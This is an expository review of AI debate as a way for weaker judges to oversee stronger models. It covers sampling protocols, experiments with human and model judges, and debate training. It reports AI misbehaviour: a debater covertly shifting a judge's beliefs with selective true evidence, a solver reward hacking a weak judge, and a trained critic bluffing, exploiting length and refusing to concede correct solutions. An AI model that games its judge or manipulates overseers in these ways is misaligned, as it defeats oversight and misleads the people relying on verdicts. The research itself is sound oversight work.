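The debate usually continues inside the part that Bob picks, so the chances of catching a false claim at each level multiply. With three levels and a one-in-four chance at each, a single debate catches a false claim at least 1 time in 64. About 190 debates would catch it 95 per cent of the time. Checking everything would mean examining 99 × 99 × 99, or nearly a million, claims.

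This improves on the prover-estimator protocol because its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking for verdicts, so an argument with 1,000 essential steps still has to be searched almost step by step.

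It also changes why the judge can trust what he hasn't checked. He relies on a random sample, as an auditor does, whereas in the original proposal he relied on an able opponent to choose the weakest point. Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together. A juror could similarly look up a few of Moss's sources at random, though he would often need a toxicologist to judge what they show.

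### Right verdicts that leave a wrong impression

A debater can also win honestly and still use the debate for another purpose. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so deserves to win. But that debater has more true evidence than it needs, so it can choose evidence that also points to neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict but also comes to suspect neglected maintenance, although nobody debated the cause.

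Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a 2024 debate protocol in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the other objects to any that are clearly wrong. Both have to estimate the probabilities, so the rules must tolerate small errors. The first debater can therefore shift every report slightly in the same direction without giving the opponent grounds to object, and still win almost as often. Each shift reveals very little, but over many rounds the shifts can reveal a lot about something that is not in dispute.

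The proof measures how much information the transcript carries, so it doesn't show how strongly a debate would influence a human judge. Costello and colleagues' experiment suggests that people could be swayed, since an AI told to use only accurate arguments still raised belief in mostly false conspiracy theories. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent object to a consistent drift across many reports as well as to a single bad one. This catches smaller pushes but gives the judge more to check, and it wouldn't stop a debater from choosing which true facts about a bridge to present.

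Human experts can do the same thing. Suppose diabetes did cause the numbness in the worker's feet, and Moss proves it with accurate records of the worker's weight and missed appointments. The jurors would be right about the solvent, but they might also conclude that the worker's illness was his own fault. Keller would have little reason to dispute that, because doing so wouldn't change the verdict.

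## Experiments on judging AI debates

These proofs assume that the debaters play well and that the judge can reliably check the last step. Researchers have also tested whether real judges, both people and language models, pick the right answer more often after reading a debate. Most of these experiments use a simpler format than Irving and colleagues proposed. The debaters argue for a few rounds, and nothing forces them to narrow the dispute to a claim the judge can check.

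### The usual design

Researchers usually take a question with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and assign one to each debater. The debaters are often two copies of the same model. The judge, who has less information or less ability than the debaters, reads the exchange and picks an answer. A judge who guesses will be right half the time.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single speaker argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, where a model also tries to win approval without facing an opponent.

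Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat, because hearing both sides will work better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They instead measure how much more a judge believes a speaker who defends the truth than one who defends a falsehood, using the logarithm of the ratio of the judge's confidence in each speaker's answer. If the judge ends up 80 per cent confident in the truthful speaker's answer and 60 per cent confident in the other's, the ratio is 1.33 and its logarithm is 0.29. The measure works much like a likelihood ratio for the observation that a speaker convinced the judge. In their small test on 100 school maths problems, debate gave the truth the largest advantage, and consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone.

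### Debaters who can quote a hidden text

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters, most of them from a university debate team. The debaters argued about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The judges were novices, since in 91 per cent of debates they began between 45 and 55 per cent confident in either answer. They chose the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies.

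A certified quotation turns an esoteric statement into an exoteric one. It is as if Moss could show the listener any page of the worker's medical file and he could see that the page was real. She would still choose the page, so he would need Keller to show him the others. In 46 per cent of the judges' mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which suggests the judges relied largely on content.

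Michael and colleagues hid how long each debater took to write. The dishonest debater often took longer, so the judge saw neither speech until both were ready. Speed would have been a useful sign of which answer was easier to defend, but not of which debater knew more, since both had read the story.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used stronger models, reported that debates between them helped judges in this hidden-text setting, and that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found the same pattern for debate but not for consultancy.

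Persuasive debaters may have helped judges mainly by choosing better quotations. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can also read the story. So some of the benefit seems to come from finding evidence for the judge, which an unbiased search engine could also do.

### Debaters who only know more

In other experiments, the judge sees the same material as the debaters but is a weaker model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested this setup on mathematics, programming, logic and image questions. Debate still beat consultancy, though by less than in the hidden-text experiments, and it did not reliably beat the judge answering alone.

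Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps in this setting. One model tried to solve a programming problem or a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, which requires inferring a rule from example grids. A critic running on the same model then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well they identify correct solutions and how well they identify incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

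The table shows how much debate improved this score over a consultancy in which the solver chose its own answer, and how often the judges worked through the problem themselves when they reached a correct verdict.

| Task | Debater and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge did its own checking, in consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% and 98% |
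| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% and 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% and 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% and 53% |

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better. A simpler prompt for the first pairing reduced the gain to 7.3 points, so the size of the gain also depends on the instructions.

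The judges that gained seem to have done so by checking content, and one good objection was enough if they checked it. When Elasky and colleagues removed the speeches that followed the critic's opening statement, scores hardly changed, and the judges gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Goldman's cue depends on who answers whose objections, so it cannot have contributed much here.

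In the last two pairings, the judges tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of testing it. The critics in those pairings were no better than the judges, so deferring to them couldn't have helped, and the results don't show that treating a critic as a witness fails in general. None of the five pairings combined a critic that was better than the judge with a judge that didn't test the critic's disagreement.

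In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a rewritten account, Elasky and colleagues add a maths setting and say that debate helps only if the judge itself is above a certain level of ability. Very weak judges may do better if the speakers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of competing. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3 per cent on average but worsened stronger judges' results by 2.8 and 3.7 per cent. A judge who can't follow an argument may find an agreed chain of steps easier to check. However, cooperating speakers could settle on the same falsehood, a worry Irving and colleagues raised.

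### Human judges who already have an opinion

The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* were 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued for and against claims and cited sources, and the judges could ask questions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent across 448 debates, but fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent, across 448 consultancies.

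When a single adviser argued against a judge's initial opinion, the judge changed their mind 75 per cent of the time if the adviser was right and 51 per cent of the time if it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, so a judge who initially gave the adviser even odds of being right should be only 60 per cent confident in it after switching.

Part of debate's advantage was that it turned fewer correct opinions into wrong ones. Among judges with mainstream views, this happened in 9 per cent of debates and 23 per cent of consultancies. A judge could avoid this error without following either argument, by noticing that the speakers disagreed and keeping his opinion. But that wouldn't explain the 7-point rise in accuracy after the debates, so the judges must have used something in the exchange. The experiment can't show whether it was the cited evidence or the way the debaters responded to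 each other.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each pair in three turns of up to 100 words. They divided 507 participants among five conditions, and about half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. In some conditions, participants also discussed the question with other people or with AI models.

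People's accuracy in judging a statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate about it, a statistically significant gain. The percentages fit a group of 92, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after. After a consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change.

The 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started below chance. If everyone in it had tossed a coin after reading, accuracy would have risen to about 50 per cent, so just over half of the gain could come from people losing confidence in a false belief. The two groups' final scores differ by only 9 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. However, when Carro and colleagues pooled the debate group with other participants, who read a debate before discussing it in groups, 61.3 per cent chose correctly after the debate, which is clearly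 better than guessing.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned. For example, after a debate about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or merely supported research, the judge might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on these related questions was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent after it, but the gain was not significant. If it is real, judges formed a belief about the topic as well as about the statement debated. They could have formed it either by following the argument or by trusting whichever debater seemed to have won.

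The judges in these debates could consider which account was more coherent, but they had no quotations to check or other confirmation of what the speakers said, so they probably relied on performance more than Michael and colleagues' judges did. Their confidence was fairly informative, since judges who were at least 75 per cent confident after the debate were right 74 per cent of the time.

Taking a majority vote also helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped individual answers this way, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3 per cent. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before it and 62.2 per cent after. Discussion had helped Salerno and colleagues' mock jurors, but after a debate about mirror life, perhaps no one had noticed a flaw they could explain to the others.

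### AI judges in the same debates

Carro and colleagues also had language models judge the debates. In some runs they told the models to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic, so that they would start out wrong about as often as people did. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after a debate, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Judge | No assigned belief, before and after | Assigned belief, before and after |
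|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 and 90* | 52 and 53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 and 96 | 53 and 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 and 91 | 50 and 60* |
| GPT-4o | 86 and 85 | 54 and 61* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 and 79 | 52 and 51 |

Three smaller open models all did worse after the debates when they had no assigned belief. One of them, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, about what it would have scored by guessing.

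Without an assigned belief, the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could do little to improve their accuracy and could lead them to switch from right answers to wrong ones. Assigning beliefs left more room for improvement, but the models may have treated the beliefs as instructions to play a part. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent when its assigned belief was true and fell from 13 to 8 per cent when it was false. It seems to have used the debate to find support for the part it was playing.

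In panels made up of copies of one model, AI judges in the minority often gave in to the majority during discussion. In three-judge panels, they gave up a correct answer 25.8 per cent of the time and a wrong answer 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and assigned personalities, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. With seven judges, discussion in these mixed panels raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent.

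Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief. This fits the human judges fairly well, since they knew little about the topics. If so, experiments with AI judges may reveal little about people, and vice versa.

### Debaters who believe what they argue

If judges go by performance, it matters whether speakers perform better when defending what they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this on 145 moral and political questions. They identified each model's opinion by asking the same question several times and in different words. They then had four models debate one another, with a weaker model as the judge. All four won more often when they argued for their own opinion, even though another model preferred the arguments they made against it.

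This result is encouraging for a judge who relies on performance, but it has another possible explanation. Language models learn from similar texts, so the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions and found arguments for those opinions more convincing. The judge reached the same verdict in about 85 per cent of debates on the same question, whichever models were debating, which suggests that its own view mattered a great deal. The questions had no agreed answers, so nobody could check whether its verdicts were right.

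When the debaters in the experiment spoke in turn, the judge also favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings, although speaking order has nothing to do with knowledge.

### Training with debate

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave early evidence on how models adapt to a judge during training, which tests of finished models can't show. Judges became more accurate as models trained to win debates, but not when models trained to persuade them as consultants.

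Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve competition maths problems. A weaker Gemini model, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, acted as judge and set the reward for each solution. When the judge saw only the solution, the solver gradually learned to earn rewards for wrong solutions, which researchers call reward hacking. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

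Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, trained alongside the solver, that earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and so did the solver. On problems held back for testing, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic. A solver trained on the known answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The critic also kept accuracy from collapsing after the peak. This matters more than the higher peak because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

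The critic also learned to exploit the judge. When its critiques could be any length, it soon won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit them to between 50 and 150 words. They think some such limit is necessary with current models, though it also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. The critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it got no reward for doing so and eventually almost stopped conceding. Keller's admission that Moss was right would be unusually good evidence for a layperson, but a speaker who gains only by winning has a reason never to concede.

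When the judge could hardly solve the problems itself, the critic often bluffed and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply kept the judge accurate for longer, and the judge went back to examining the mathematics. By contrast, Elasky and colleagues found that later speeches added nothing, but their judges were not facing critics trained to fool them. A rebuttal may be most useful for exposing a bluff, though Kenton and colleagues also saw the solver's replies become more aggressive.

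In a further test, a critic trained with the right answers learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar project by Wells and colleagues, who used easier maths problems. The solver became more accurate there too, even though the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Training can work even when the judge's individual verdicts are unreliable. Suppose that 80 per cent of solutions are correct, and a judge accepts 40 per cent of the correct ones and 10 per cent of the incorrect ones. The judge is then right only half the time, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to earn a reward as an incorrect one.

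The newer protocols have had less testing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models as prover and estimator on questions about long texts, and they report that the theory's assumptions did not hold in practice.

### A design that would separate content from performance

These experiments rarely test Goldman's inference directly. The debaters usually know the same amount, so a judge who picks the right answer has not learned which speaker knows more.

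A researcher could let one debater read the whole story and the other only half of it, then choose at random which of them defends the right answer. Judges who can check the content and care about nothing else might choose the right answer 75 per cent of the time, whoever defends it. Judges who respond only to the better-informed debater's performance might choose the right answer 75 per cent of the time when she defends it and 25 per cent when her opponent does. They would side with the better-informed debater 75 per cent of the time but be right only half the time overall.

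Real judges would probably fall somewhere in between. If they chose correctly in 85 per cent of debates when the better-informed speaker was right and 65 per cent when she was wrong, the right answer would win 75 per cent of the time and the better-informed speaker 60 per cent. A win would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of greater knowledge. The researcher should let the speakers prepare equally and swap who goes first, so that an advantage from practice or position isn't mistaken for one from knowledge.

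Even then, a true answer may help a poorly informed speaker perform well, so the researcher would need versions of each debate that each remove one kind of evidence. One group of judges could read the claims and quotations in random order without speakers' names, which would hide who had answered whom. Another could see only a record of which objections the speakers answered, conceded or ignored.

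An editor could do the same with Keller and Moss, replacing every toxicological term in their hour of argument with an invented word and leaving the questions, replies and silences as they were. Listeners who still picked the better toxicologist more often than chance would have to be judging by the performance.
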